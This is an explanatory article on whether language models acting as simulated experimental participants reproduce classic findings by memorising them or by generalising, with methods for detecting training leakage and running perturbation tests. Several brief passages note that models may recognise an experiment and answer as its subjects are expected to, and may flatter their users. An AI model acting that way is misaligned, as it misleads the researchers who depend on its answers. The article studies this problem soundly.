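# Do language models reproduce published human experiments by memorisation or by generalisation?

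## Simulated participants and the ways a model can match a published result

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Much of that text records what people think, choose and do, so a model can also write the answer a person might give to a question. Since the early 2020s, social scientists have used this ability to run experiments without human subjects. They give a model a study's instructions and questions, prompt it to answer as a human subject would, and treat its answers as data. A model used this way is called a *simulated participant*. The published human study whose result the researcher hopes to reproduce is called the *source experiment*.

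Simulated participants often reproduce published results. This may be because the model's training text included the experiment, or because the model learned information about people that also applies to situations nobody has written about.

### How a simulated experiment runs

The researcher writes a prompt with up to three parts: a persona, the text that human subjects read, and the question they answered. Some simulations have no persona. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) asked about the fairness of a shop's price rise and used personas that ranged from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian". *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) replicated classic studies and varied only the participant's title and surname, such as "Ms. Olson".

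A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and the software draws from those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a test built on 12 human studies, sets it to 1.0 to get the variation that a simulated population needs, and bases the number of simulated participants on the size of the original sample. Horton and colleagues collected 100 answers for every combination of persona and price. Each request starts with no memory of earlier ones, so one persona can go through every condition of an experiment, whereas a human subject who did so would soon notice what the experimenter was changing.

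This example uses invented numbers. The vignette (a short description of a situation) reads, "A neighbour borrows your bicycle and returns it a day late." The neighbour apologises in one condition and does not mention the delay in the other. The question is how willing you would be to lend the bicycle again, from 1 to 7. Five samples from the model with the apology are 5, 6, 5, 4 and 5, an average of 5.0. Five without it are 3, 4, 3, 2 and 3, an average of 3.0. The *treatment effect* is the difference in average response between two conditions of an experiment, which is 2.0 here. In the invented source experiment, people averaged 4.6 with the apology and 3.4 without it, an effect of 1.2. The model's effect is in the right direction but two thirds too large.

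Suppose a second model averages 6.0 and 4.8. Both averages are 1.4 points too high, and further off than the first model's, but the treatment effect is 1.2, the same as in the human data. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether the simulated sample resembles the population from whether the experimental relationship carries over to the model. Drawing more samples helps with neither. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, notes that repeated samples from one model are far more alike than any group of people. A thousand draws give a very precise estimate of the model's own average, but that average can still be wrong about humans.

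### The Asch study and its traces in the training data

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated a student among six to eight others and asked each person in turn to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. The others were confederates, people secretly working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People who match such lines without group pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects accepted the majority's wrong answer in 36.8% of their choices, though about a quarter never did. Errors rose with the number of opponents up to a point, from 3.6% with one to 31.8% with three. Having one truthful partner cut errors to a quarter of the usual rate.

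Later experiments have replicated the result. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with 210 subjects and found an error rate of 33%, or 25% when correct answers earned money. They also cite an earlier analysis of 44 close replications, which found an average error rate of 25%.

Anyone who wants to run Asch's study on a large language model has a problem, because the training data probably includes his procedure, the percentages, the replications and decades of textbook summaries. Horton and colleagues think that models have trained on most, if not all, published social science. Accounts of the result differ. Franzen and Mader's introduction gives Asch's figure as 35%, and the article *Manufacturing Pessimism* gives it as about 32%. Textbooks also tend to emphasise conformity. Jarrett (2015), in *Textbook coverage of this classic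 social psychology study has become increasingly biased*, describes a survey by the psychologist Richard Griggs of 20 introductory textbooks, in which 14 gave the share of answers that followed the group and only one gave the larger share that did not. A model that has learned from such summaries that people conform could conform much more often than Asch's students did.

The general name for this problem is *training leakage*, which means that a model's training data include the items it is tested on. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state that a model's score on a researcher's test set reflects its performance on new material if and only if the test set and the training data do not overlap. Aher and colleagues had already asked for something similar, since otherwise a model "may simply repeat the prior data", but conceded that the rule is hard to enforce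 on models that other people have trained. The usual remedy is to test a model on experiments that first appeared after its *training cutoff*, the date after which no text entered its training data, because these cannot have leaked. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the makers of the largest commercial models typically do not release their training data, so researchers often have only the cutoff to rely on.

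Leakage does not by itself explain any particular answer, though. An experiment can appear in the training text and still have little influence on how the model responds to the same materials.

### Five routes to the same result

A text-only model cannot see Asch's cards, so the experimenter has to describe the lines in text. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) explains that Asch's design works because subjects can see the right answer for themselves, so a text version needs another baseline that is just as obvious. The experimenter could provide one by stating the lengths, for example a standard line of 15 units and choices of 12, 15 and 19, and then tell the model that five earlier participants all chose 19. If the model chooses 19 in about a third of its samples, much as Asch's students might have, it could have reached that result in at least five ways.

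*Recall* is producing a result because the experiment's text or its finding was in the training data. In recall of the text, the prompt overlaps with a stored passage, perhaps the published instructions or an account of a session, and the model continues that passage. Recall of the finding does not need matching words. In training, the model has learned to associate this kind of situation, judging lines alongside a unanimous group, with the statement that about a third of answers went along with the group, and its probabilities reflect that association.

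*Recognition* is identifying which experiment is being run and giving the response its subjects are known to give. For example, the model identifies the prompt as an Asch study and answers as Asch's subjects did. Bose compares this to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. Asch wondered whether human subjects in earlier experiments on suggestion were likewise giving the answers "they thought good subjects were expected to give".

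*Surface matching* is answering based on how closely the prompt's wording resembles familiar text, regardless of what the prompt means. The familiar text need not be about Asch, and could be stories in which everybody says one thing and the newcomer agrees. A model doing this can be recognised because its answer stays the same when the meaning changes. For example, if the prompt adds that the other five were looking at a different card, the model still agrees with them.

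*Generalisation* is matching human responses in situations that the training data did not contain. Asch's original item is in the training data, so strictly no answer to it can demonstrate generalisation, and the test has to use a different situation.

An experimenter can replace the lines in Asch's conformity experiment with strings of symbols. The standard might be "%&&#", with one of the three choices identical to it and all five confederates picking one of the others. Bose uses a substitution of this kind. It makes it at least partly possible to distinguish the ways a model could match the published result.

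| Route | What the model would do with the strings |
|---|---|
| Recall of the text | Find no stored passage to continue, and most likely pick the matching string |
| Recall of the finding | Pick the matching string if the finding is tied to lines; sometimes follow the group if it is tied to unanimous groups in general |
| Recognition | Follow the group for as long as the set-up still gives the experiment away |
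| Surface matching | Follow the group if the familiar wording about the other participants remains; stop if that wording goes too |
| Generalisation | Follow the group about as often as people do when they face the same strings |

Only the last row depends on how people respond to strings, which we can't infer from Asch's 36.8%. Franzen and Mader mention experiments in which groups swayed judgments of circles, number series and the length of sounds, so people would probably conform to some extent with strings too. The rate is unknown until someone tests people with the strings. If the model does keep following the group, recall of the text looks unlikely, but recognition remains possible.

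### Why the routes overlap

These routes are matters of degree, and a single answer can draw on several. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make the idea of degree exact for passages of text. For them, memorisation is the information a model holds about a specific dataset, and generalisation is what it holds about the process that produced the data. They measure both by compression, that is, by how few bits it takes to write a passage down with a model's help:

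memorisation of a passage = bits needed with a reference model − bits needed with the reference model and the trained model together

The reference model represents general knowledge of the process. If a passage takes 60 bits to encode with the reference model alone and 20 when the trained model is also available (both numbers are invented), the trained model has memorised 40 bits of it. Any competent model of English could predict most of the ordinary phrasing in a paragraph about Asch, but not the number "36.8", so savings on that number would be a sign of memorisation. The measure applies to passages, not to a simulated participant's behaviour, but it shows why memorisation is better treated as a matter of degree than as a yes-or-no question. Morris and colleagues add that getting a model to output a string is weak evidence of memorisation, since a model can give the sum of two numbers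 without having seen that sum.

Memorisation and generalisation may even share mechanisms inside a model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced the internal connections that models used on noisy training examples they had memorised, and compared them with the connections used on new problems. The connections used for generalisation appeared to be a subset of those used for memorisation. The paper studied reasoning tasks, not social behaviour, so its findings are only suggestive here.

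Generalisation depends on training data as well. Horton and colleagues describe two students who study a book for an exam in game theory. One memorises the answer to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, and cannot solve it when the payoffs change. The other memorises the definition of an equilibrium and can solve new games. Similarly, a model might learn from accounts of Asch's study that people give way to a unanimous group, and much less so when they have an ally, and apply this correctly to strings of symbols. That would be generalisation, even though the model learned the pattern from accounts of Asch's own study. The important question is how far the model's answers continue to match people's as the tasks become less like the training text.

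### Three claims that a match might support

If the simulated participants behave like Asch's students, we can conclude at least that the model predicts people's behaviour. A lookup table of published results could also predict behaviour in published experiments.

A stronger conclusion is that the model holds *internalised social information*, meaning information about how people behave that it can apply to new situations. If so, it would give the right response to strings, a smaller group, or an ally who speaks up, even without a published result for each case.

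The strongest claim is that the model has the human disposition itself, and gives way to majorities when it answers as itself, say as one of several AI agents checking a calculation. This doesn't follow from the other two claims, just as a novelist can write a convincing coward without being one. Bose distinguishes at the outset between producing the response pattern of a bias and having the bias. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "alienness" for output that resembles human behaviour on the surface but comes from mechanisms unlike ours. A model could also defer to groups itself and still be a poor guide to when people do. Models tend to produce answers that please their users, and a model might defer to groups for a similar reason.

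### Who needs the answer

Psychologists and economists want simulated participants mainly for piloting. Horton and colleagues suggest using them to try out wordings, explore many versions of a design and estimate how many human subjects a study will need. Firms that want to replace survey respondents have more at stake, because they may then have no human data to check the results against. Hullman and colleagues cite research that treats models' realistic responses to price changes as a reason to use them to learn about consumer preferences.

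Both groups tend to check a model against studies with known results and then use it where no result exists. If the model matched the known results through recall, the check is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a model matches 18 of 20 published studies, 15 of them through recall. It matched only three of the five studies where recall was no help. A firm using the model to test a new product would believe its record is 18 out of 20, but the relevant record is three out of five. Such checks seldom use new material. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects found only one that tested the models on novel scenarios.

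A model that has memorised published effects will also reproduce those that fail when other laboratories repeat the experiment. Horton and colleagues warn that this can make a fragile simulation look robust. A researcher who took the match as independent support could then spend a grant studying an effect that doesn't exist.

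## Replications of published experiments and checks for prior exposure

In a direct replication, a researcher gives a model the materials of a published experiment, more or less as printed, and compares its answers with the published result. Researchers have done this for several hundred findings. In the largest collections, models reproduce about three quarters of the main effects, meaning the effects of a single manipulation by itself.

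### Four classic experiments

Aher and colleagues published one of the earliest sets of replications in 2022 and revised it in 2023. They used OpenAI models ranging from very small ones to GPT-4, but the most capable model in the first three of their four experiments was text-davinci-002.

The first was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and a second player accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people typically turn down low ones. Aher and colleagues tested every whole-dollar offer with 10,000 pairs of names. With text-davinci-002, simulated responders almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, which is close to what people do. With the four smaller models, the size of the offer barely affected responses. Two accepted nearly everything,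 one rejected nearly everything, and with the fourth, 60% of responders accepted an offer of $0.

The second experiment used garden-path sentences, which are grammatical but which readers tend to misread at first, such as "While the thief hid the jewelry that was elegant and expensive sparkled brightly." A comma after "hid" removes the difficulty. For all 24 sentences from an earlier psycholinguistic study, text-davinci-002 judged the version without the comma ungrammatical more often than the version with it. Since those sentences were probably in the model's training data, Aher and colleagues wrote 24 new ones. The main result held, but of the two types of verb used, the one that was harder for the model in the published sentences was easier in the new ones.

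The third experiment was Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience. An experimenter told each subject to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks, in 30 steps up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, who pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped answering. Of Milgram's 40 subjects, 26 (65%) continued to the end. In the simulation, the model wrote what the subject did at each step. The same model, given a second prompt, classified the action as a shock or a refusal, and the program added the experimenter's scripted reply. Of 100 simulated subjects, 75 continued to the end, and 23 of the 25 who stopped did so after the 300-volt step.

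Aher and colleagues also wrote a new obedience scenario for this experiment. The subject believes the study is about which voices keep drivers awake, and must "submerge" a driver who drives dangerously. After the 20th submersion the driver stops driving and honks the horn, and after the 22nd the driver makes no sound. Again 75 of 100 simulated subjects obeyed past the point where the victim stopped responding, and refusals clustered after those two steps. None of the wording came from Milgram, so the model could not have been continuing a stored passage. It could still have recognised the experiment, because the new scenario has the same 30 steps and a victim who stops cooperating at the 20th, a resemblance Aher and colleagues acknowledge. They had no human subjects for the driving scenario, so nobody knows whether people would obey at the same rate.

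The fourth experiment was about the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the median of many people's guesses is often close to the truth even when most of the guesses are poor. It used ten general-knowledge questions, five from a published study and five new. The table gives the median answer to each published question and, in brackets, the width of the range that holds the middle half of the answers. The model davinci is an early version of GPT-3 without the later training in following instructions and being truthful that text-davinci-003 received.

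| Question | Correct answer | People | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 206 | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (0) |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 660 | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) |
| 100 °C in Fahrenheit | 212 | 200 (195) | 100 (132) | 212 (0) |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 687 | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 687 (0) |
| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

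With text-davinci-003, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, including the new ones. Aher and colleagues call this the "hyper-accuracy distortion". They suspect that training the models to be truthful causes it, but OpenAI has not released enough detail about these models to confirm this. If the model had been reproducing the published study, its answers would have been scattered and often wrong, like those of the human subjects. It gave the correct facts instead, so a model's memory can make its answers less like a published result as well as more like it.

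### Replications in bulk

Four famous experiments are a small and unusual sample. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 experiments from leading psychology and management journals with language models. In the paper's 2025 version, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects, but only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which the effect of one manipulation depends on another.

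Replication rates were similar in other collections of experiments. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) covered 133 published findings about the effects of media. The simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27%). *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested 11 models on nine laboratory experiments from operations management, the study of how firms run supply chains and services. The Qwen model with 72 billion parameters replicated seven of them, and the one with 7 billion replicated three. Nearly every model failed to replicate at least one experiment, most often a study of how waiting times affect purchases.

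The least encouraging finding in the Cui study is that the models produced a statistically significant result in 68% to 83% of cases where the original human result was not significant. The models' effects were also two to three times as large as the human ones on Fisher's z, a common scale for effect sizes.

Li Ning, who led the project, gave a likely explanation in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*. Responses from repeated calls to one model vary much less than responses from people in the same condition, who differ from one another and whose minds wander. Significance tests compare the difference between two groups with the variation within each group, so less variation makes a small difference more likely to be statistically significant.

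In an invented example, two groups of 100 people each differ by 0.2 points on average on a seven-point scale. If the standard deviation (the typical distance of an answer from its group's average) is 1.5, the test statistic is about 0.9, well below the usual significance threshold of about 2. If a model's answers show the same difference but have a standard deviation of 0.5, the statistic is about 2.8, which is significant.

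This matters for anyone who wants to use simulated participants to screen ideas. In an earlier version of the study, which used only GPT-4, the model returned a significant result for 86% of all main effects, compared with 77% in the human data, and for 72% of those that were not significant in people. These figures imply that about 91% of the effects that were significant in people were also significant in GPT-4, in either direction. Suppose a laboratory screens 100 ideas, half of them correct, and the same rates apply. GPT-4 would return a significant result for about 45 of the correct ideas and 36 of the wrong ones. If the laboratory kept only the ideas with significant results, 56% of them would be correct, compared with 50% if it picked ideas at random.

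That estimate may be too harsh, because some of the null results in the human studies could be real effects that the studies were too small to detect, a possibility Cui and colleagues raise. They also found that GPT-4 ranked effects by size moderately well, with a correlation of 0.46 between the original and simulated effects, which they describe as comparable to earlier replications with human subjects.

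The models did much worse on socially sensitive subjects. In the GPT-4 analysis, the odds of a successful replication were about a quarter as high for studies involving race or ethnicity as for other studies, and about half as high for studies involving ethics. Researchers at Tsinghua University report that the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when told to ignore social norms. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the safeguards that developers train into the models.

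If models simply looked up published results, they would reproduce null results too and would have no special difficulty with studies of race. Both failures therefore count against the simplest version of the memorisation explanation. It is harder to rule out that models recall only the positive findings, because summaries of a paper usually omit its null results. The false positives also fit a model that infers from the scenario what the experimenter expects and answers accordingly, which it could do even if the scenario was not in its training data.

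### Why a match on a known study settles so little

Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model relying on recall would reproduce 90% of well-known effects and a model relying on generalisation would reproduce 80%. A successful replication is then 90/80, or 1.125, times as likely under recall. Someone who initially gave each explanation a 50% chance would now give recall about 53%. If the two figures were reversed, a successful replication would favour generalisation by the same small amount.

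In the Milgram simulation, recall, recognition, surface matching and generalisation all predict high obedience and a cluster of refusals at 300 volts. Recall and recognition would produce that pattern because textbooks describe it. Surface matching would produce it if stories about obedient subordinates usually follow the same pattern, and generalisation would produce it if the model has learned how people behave under orders. All four could also explain the close match between model and human moral judgements that Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023.

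Findings that look more informative often fit more than one explanation too. Larger models replicate more experiments, which could be because they have learned more about people, but they also memorise more text. Models reproduce fewer interactions than main effects, perhaps because interactions are harder to predict or because textbooks seldom mention them. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* offers a third explanation, which is that interactions need more statistical power to detect and also replicate less often in people. When Cui and colleagues had to adapt an experiment's scenarios for GPT-4, its odds of replicating were about 57% of those for other experiments. Changing the published text may have weakened recall, or these studies may have been harder for a model to follow.

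Researchers have therefore tried to find out directly whether a model already knows a study.

### Continuing the text and searching the training data

The most literal check is to give the model the first half of a passage from the experiment, such as the instructions to subjects or the vignette, ask for the rest, and measure how closely the continuation overlaps with the original. Nori and colleagues used a test of this kind in 2023 to check whether GPT-4 had memorised medical exam questions, and found no sign that it had.

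When a model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. Reproducing a short or conventional passage is weaker evidence, because a fluent writer could guess that a vignette about two suspects in separate cells will go on to list their prison sentences. Failure to reproduce a passage is even weaker evidence about exposure, because the model may have memorised the passage but need a different prompt to produce it, or its developer may have trained it not to recite published text. The main limitation is that this check tests only recall of the text. A model can report that most of Milgram's subjects went on to 450 volts without being able to recite any of his procedure.

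If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it for a published experiment. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text on which it trains its OLMo models, so anyone can search it for a sentence from an experiment's vignette. A match proves that the passage was in the data, though the model may have learned little from one copy among trillions of words. If there is no match, the data may still describe the experiment in different words, as in a summary, translation or lecture notes. Outsiders cannot do this check on commercial models whose training data is secret.

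### Asking for the published effect size

A second check is to ask the model about the finding. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could serve as a data analyst. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 the original data and a claim from each of 180 published studies, and asked it to write code to test the claim. The study had no simulated participants, but prior exposure to a published result could still have biased the model's analysis towards that result.

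Holtdirk and colleagues ran a separate memorisation test. They gave the model each paper's reference and claim, without the data, and asked whether it knew the paper. If it answered yes, it was to give the main finding, the direction of the effect, the test statistic, the sample size and its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. They converted the statistic into Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. They planned to flag a study as possibly contaminated if the recalled d fell within 0.05 of the published one, so for a published effect of 0.40, the range would be 0.35 to 0.45.

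Claude Opus 4.7 reported knowing 14 of the 180 papers, but none of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published value. When given the data, it came within 0.05 for 24% of the studies that gave a usable estimate and reached the original conclusion for 80% of them. Recall of exact numbers cannot explain its performance with the data.

The test defines recall strictly, so it is prone to missing results that the model does remember. The model was instructed to write "unknown" rather than guess. Effect sizes in social science fall in a fairly narrow range, so if the model had guessed a typical value for all 14 papers, one or two guesses would probably have landed within 0.20. None did, possibly because the model left most of the numbers blank. A model can also remember a statistic correctly but get the sample size wrong, which makes the converted Cohen's d wrong.

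A larger difficulty for simulated participants is that a model can reproduce a treatment effect if it knows only which condition scored higher. Someone who took a psychology course ten years ago could know this for many experiments without remembering any effect sizes. The prompt did ask for the direction of the effect, and a test for simulated participants would do better to score that answer. But direction is easy to guess. If a model could guess the direction of 80% of effects correctly from the claim alone, a score of 80% would not be evidence of recall.

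Effect sizes can also produce false alarms, particularly with the wider margin. If most published effects in a field lie between 0.2 and 0.6, a model that always answers 0.4 will be within 0.20 of most of them, even if it has no information about any particular paper.

Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that a model that cannot recall an effect might still have learned something from the paper that helps it interpret the prompt or choose an analysis. They also read the model's written reasoning for signs of copying and found none. Results were similar whether or not the original analysis code was public.

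### Asking the model to name the experiment

The checks so far test for recall, but *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) describes a test for recognition. The test is part of an audit of 576 simulations, from 350 papers, in which several AI agents interact, for example by spreading rumours, bargaining or forming friendships. PIMMUR is an acronym for six design principles. The U stands for "unawareness", which means that an agent should not be able to tell what the experiment is about.

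The researchers gave the original instructions from each simulation to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and asked them to infer what was being simulated and what outcome to expect. Three models then judged the answers. An answer counted as recognition if it named the social phenomenon and correctly described how it works.

The six models recognised the experiment in 65.2% of cases. The rate was about 95% for bargaining games such as the Ultimatum Game, 84% for conformity studies such as Asch's, and 8% for simulations of crowd movement. An earlier pilot with older models averaged 50.8%, and the researchers conclude that models recognise experiments more often as they become more capable. However, the pilot covered a different and much smaller set of 39 papers, so the choice of studies may explain some of the increase.

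A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not think about it while taking part. The researchers therefore re-ran five of the simulations after correcting the faults they had identified. Two mainly concern instructions that dictated the outcome. In a study of fake news, for instance, the original prompt included an instruction to show confirmation bias. When the researchers removed it, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. The other three concern whether the model recognised the experiment.

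One of those three tested social balance theory, which the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946. In its extended form, the theory treats a group of three people as stable if all three are friends, if two friends share an enemy, or if all three are enemies. In the original simulation, each agent saw a list of who was a friend or enemy of whom and decided whether its opinion of the others would be positive or negative. Groups ended up balanced 60.7% of the time. Agents often cited Heider's theory in their written reasoning before they chose, which is a direct sign that they recognised it. In the new version, agents talked to each other and had to work out the relationships from the conversation, and groups ended up balanced 34.4% of the time.

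The researchers then added the corrections step by step. Conversation alone made almost no difference. With individual profiles for the agents, balance was 14 percentage points below the original level, and with the purpose of the experiment hidden as well, it was 26 points below. If each step built on the one before, as the description suggests, hiding the purpose accounts for about 12 of the 26 points. Recognition may not explain all of those 12 points, because the researchers hid the purpose by removing the friend-or-enemy labels and the direct question about opinions, which also left agents with less information for deciding whom to side with.

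The other two re-runs produced smaller changes. One was a herding experiment close to Asch's, in which an agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many others had chosen each option. The agent changed its answer less often when it had to infer the others' views from a round-table discussion, and the odds of a change were about 1.5 times as high in the original version. In the last re-run, agents made friends in a growing network. Hiding how many friends each agent already had left the overall pattern much the same, with a few agents still having most of the friendships.

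Asking a model to name the experiment produces false positives as a test of prior exposure. A clever reader can infer the purpose of a transparent experiment without having heard of it, and human subjects often do. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne, in which an effect appeared only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. High recognition rates therefore show that models can identify the experiment from the prompts, but not how they are able to. The test can also miss exposure, because a model may have learned how people typically answer such a prompt without connecting it to a named theory.

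### Statistical signs of memorised text

The last check compares how well the model predicts a text with how much an ordinary compression program can shorten it, and doesn't require the model to answer any questions. The model's predictions are measured by perplexity, which is low when the model gave high probability to each word that came next. Memorised text has low perplexity, but so does repetitive or conventional text. A compression program such as zlib helps separate the two because it shortens files by finding repetitions within them and hasn't been trained on other text. If zlib can hardly shorten a passage that the model predicts very easily, the passage was probably in the training data more than once. The measure by Morris and colleagues uses similar reasoning, but with a reference model instead of a compression program.

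Luo and colleagues applied this check in 2024 to BrainBench, which tests whether models can predict the results of neuroscience studies. Each item pairs a real abstract with a version in which the result has been altered, and the version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. A model that had memorised the abstracts would pass without predicting anything. The comparison with zlib showed no sign that the models had memorised them, but it did show the pattern typical of memorised text for the Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet.

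The check detects only familiar wording. If a model had been trained on ten news articles about a neuroscience result but never on the abstract, the abstract would look unfamiliar even though the model had learned the result. The check can also wrongly flag a text that is predictable for reasons zlib cannot detect. The sentence "Participants gave informed consent and received course credit" contains little repetition, but any model trained on psychology papers will predict it easily. Running the check requires the probability of every word in the text, which many commercial services do not provide.

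### Knowing a study and using it

All of these checks test for knowledge, which does not always influence a model's answers. In the corrected version of the social balance simulation, agents who had befriended two mutual enemies typically remarked on the imbalance but kept both friendships, contrary to what Heider's theory of such imbalances predicts. Any check for exposure would have detected knowledge of the theory and wrongly suggested that the agents' answers came from it.

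Checks for recall can also find nothing even though the published finding shaped a model's answer. Suppose a model was trained on hundreds of discussions of fairness that mention in passing that people reject insulting offers. It answers "unknown" when asked for the effect size in the first Ultimatum Game experiment, from 1982, and it cannot supply the rest of the instructions when given half of them. When it plays the game, it still rejects an offer of $1 because of what it learned from those discussions.

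Discarding every study that a model recognises would remove many studies and distort the comparison. In the PIMMUR audit, at least half of the models recognised 62% of the simulations they could assess. The studies that models recognise are the famous ones, and famous effects tend to be large and to have held up in many replications. The obscure studies that remain probably include more weak or false findings, which would be hard to reproduce even with new human subjects. If a model's success rate fell from 80% to 60% after such a filter, the cause could be that the model can no longer recall the results or that the remaining studies are worse. A researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the same study, changing its materials, and checking whether the model's answers change as people's would.

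## What a perturbation test can and cannot show

A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to an experiment's materials, made to see how the model's responses change. A *meaning-preserving perturbation*, such as a paraphrase of a vignette, changes the wording but not what happens, so people should answer as they did before. Other perturbations should change human responses. For example, changing a word or two can turn a familiar scenario into an *adversarial item*, which looks almost the same as the original but calls for a different answer.

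*Context substitution* keeps an experiment's structure but changes its story, objects or setting, for example by replacing Asch's lines with strings of symbols. People may not respond to the new version as they did to the original.

### What each route predicts

Suppose the earlier bicycle experiment, in which an apology for the late return makes people more willing to lend again, were real and famous. In a paraphrase, the man next door brings your bike back a day after he promised. In an adversarial item, the neighbour apologises for last week's noise instead of the delay, which should make the apology matter less. In a context substitution, a colleague returns your umbrella late.

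| Route | Paraphrase | Edit that changes the meaning | New story, same structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of the text | Effect shrinks or disappears, because no stored passage matches | Effect stays, because most of the words still match | Effect disappears |
| Recall of the finding | Effect stays | Effect stays | Effect stays if the model ties the finding to apologies in general, not if it ties it to bicycles |
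| Recognition | Effect stays | Effect stays, unless the edit disguises the experiment | Effect stays for as long as the design gives the experiment away |
| Surface matching | Depends on whether the new wording is familiar too | Effect stays | Depends on what the new wording resembles |
| Generalisation | Effect stays, if people's does | Effect shrinks as much as people's does | Effect changes as people's does |

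Passing a paraphrase test shows little more than that a model isn't reciting, since recall of the finding and recognition also predict a pass. The edit that changes the meaning is more informative because only generalisation predicts that the effect will shrink as much as it does in people. The rows describe pure cases, though. A model that relies on both recall and generalisation would show an effect between the published one and the one people show after the edit.

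### The retained fraction and the fresh human baseline

A common way to score these tests is the *retained fraction*:

retained fraction = effect on the perturbed version ÷ effect on the original version

Suppose the treatment effect in people is 0.50 standard deviations with the original materials and falls to 0.20 when the materials are changed. Three models match the original effect but respond differently to the change.

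| | Original effect | Perturbed effect | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A researcher who has only the published human effect of 0.50 would conclude that model A is robust and that model B has lost more than half of the effect. To see that model B is the one that matches people, the researcher needs a *fresh human baseline*, meaning new human responses to the perturbed materials. Schröder and colleagues collected one in 2025 for edited moral scenarios.

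Model A's responses barely changed after an alteration that affected people's responses, as recall of the finding, recognition and surface matching would all predict. Model C's responses changed more than people's did. It may have been reciting the original, or it may have failed to follow the new version. Model C's effect is closer to people's than model A's (0.18 away versus 0.26), so a score based only on distance would rank model C higher and would not show that the two models fail in opposite ways.

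The retained fraction also doesn't show how large the effects are. Cui and colleagues found that models often exaggerate effects. A model whose effect falls from 1.20 to 0.48 has the same retained fraction as people, 0.40, but its perturbed effect is more than twice theirs. The fraction is unstable when the original effect is small. A model whose effect goes from 0.05 to 0.10 has a retained fraction of 2.00, though the difference could easily be noise. Researchers should therefore report the original and perturbed effects alongside the fraction.

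The human baseline needs enough participants to tell the models apart. With 100 people in each condition, the 95% confidence interval around the human effect of 0.20 runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, which includes all three models' effects. With 1,000 people in each condition, it runs from 0.11 to 0.29 and excludes the effects of models A and C.

### How far one pass should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks that recall and generalisation are equally likely explanations of a model's match with a published result. The model then takes a perturbation test that a generalising model would pass 80% of the time and a recalling model 30% of the time. If it passes, the probability of generalisation is

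0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The first pass moves the odds from even to 8 to 3. A second independent pass would multiply them by 8/3 again, giving 64 to 9, or a probability of about 0.88. A failure on the first test would have changed the probability more than the pass did, lowering it from 0.50 to 0.22.

These results depend heavily on the 30%. A model that recalls the finding is much more likely to pass a paraphrase test, so a pass is weak evidence of generalisation, only slightly stronger than a successful replication of a well-known study.

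The second pass counts in full only if the tests are independent, meaning that, for a model using a given route, passing one test doesn't make it more likely to pass the other. Variants made from a single template are not independent. From the template "A [person] borrows your [object] and returns it [time] late", a researcher with ten people, ten objects and five delays can make 500 scenarios. A model that has memorised the finding that apologies restore trust may pass all 500 for the same reason. If passing one variant guarantees passing the rest, 500 passes are no more evidence than one, and the probability stays at 0.73. Treating the variants as independent would give odds of about 18,000 to 1 after ten passes.

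Most cases fall between these extremes. A standard formula in survey statistics gives the effective number of independent items as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of items and r is the correlation between their results. With 500 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about two. A researcher would probably learn more from ten scenarios based on ten different experiments than from 500 variants of one template.

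### Leakage and random sampling

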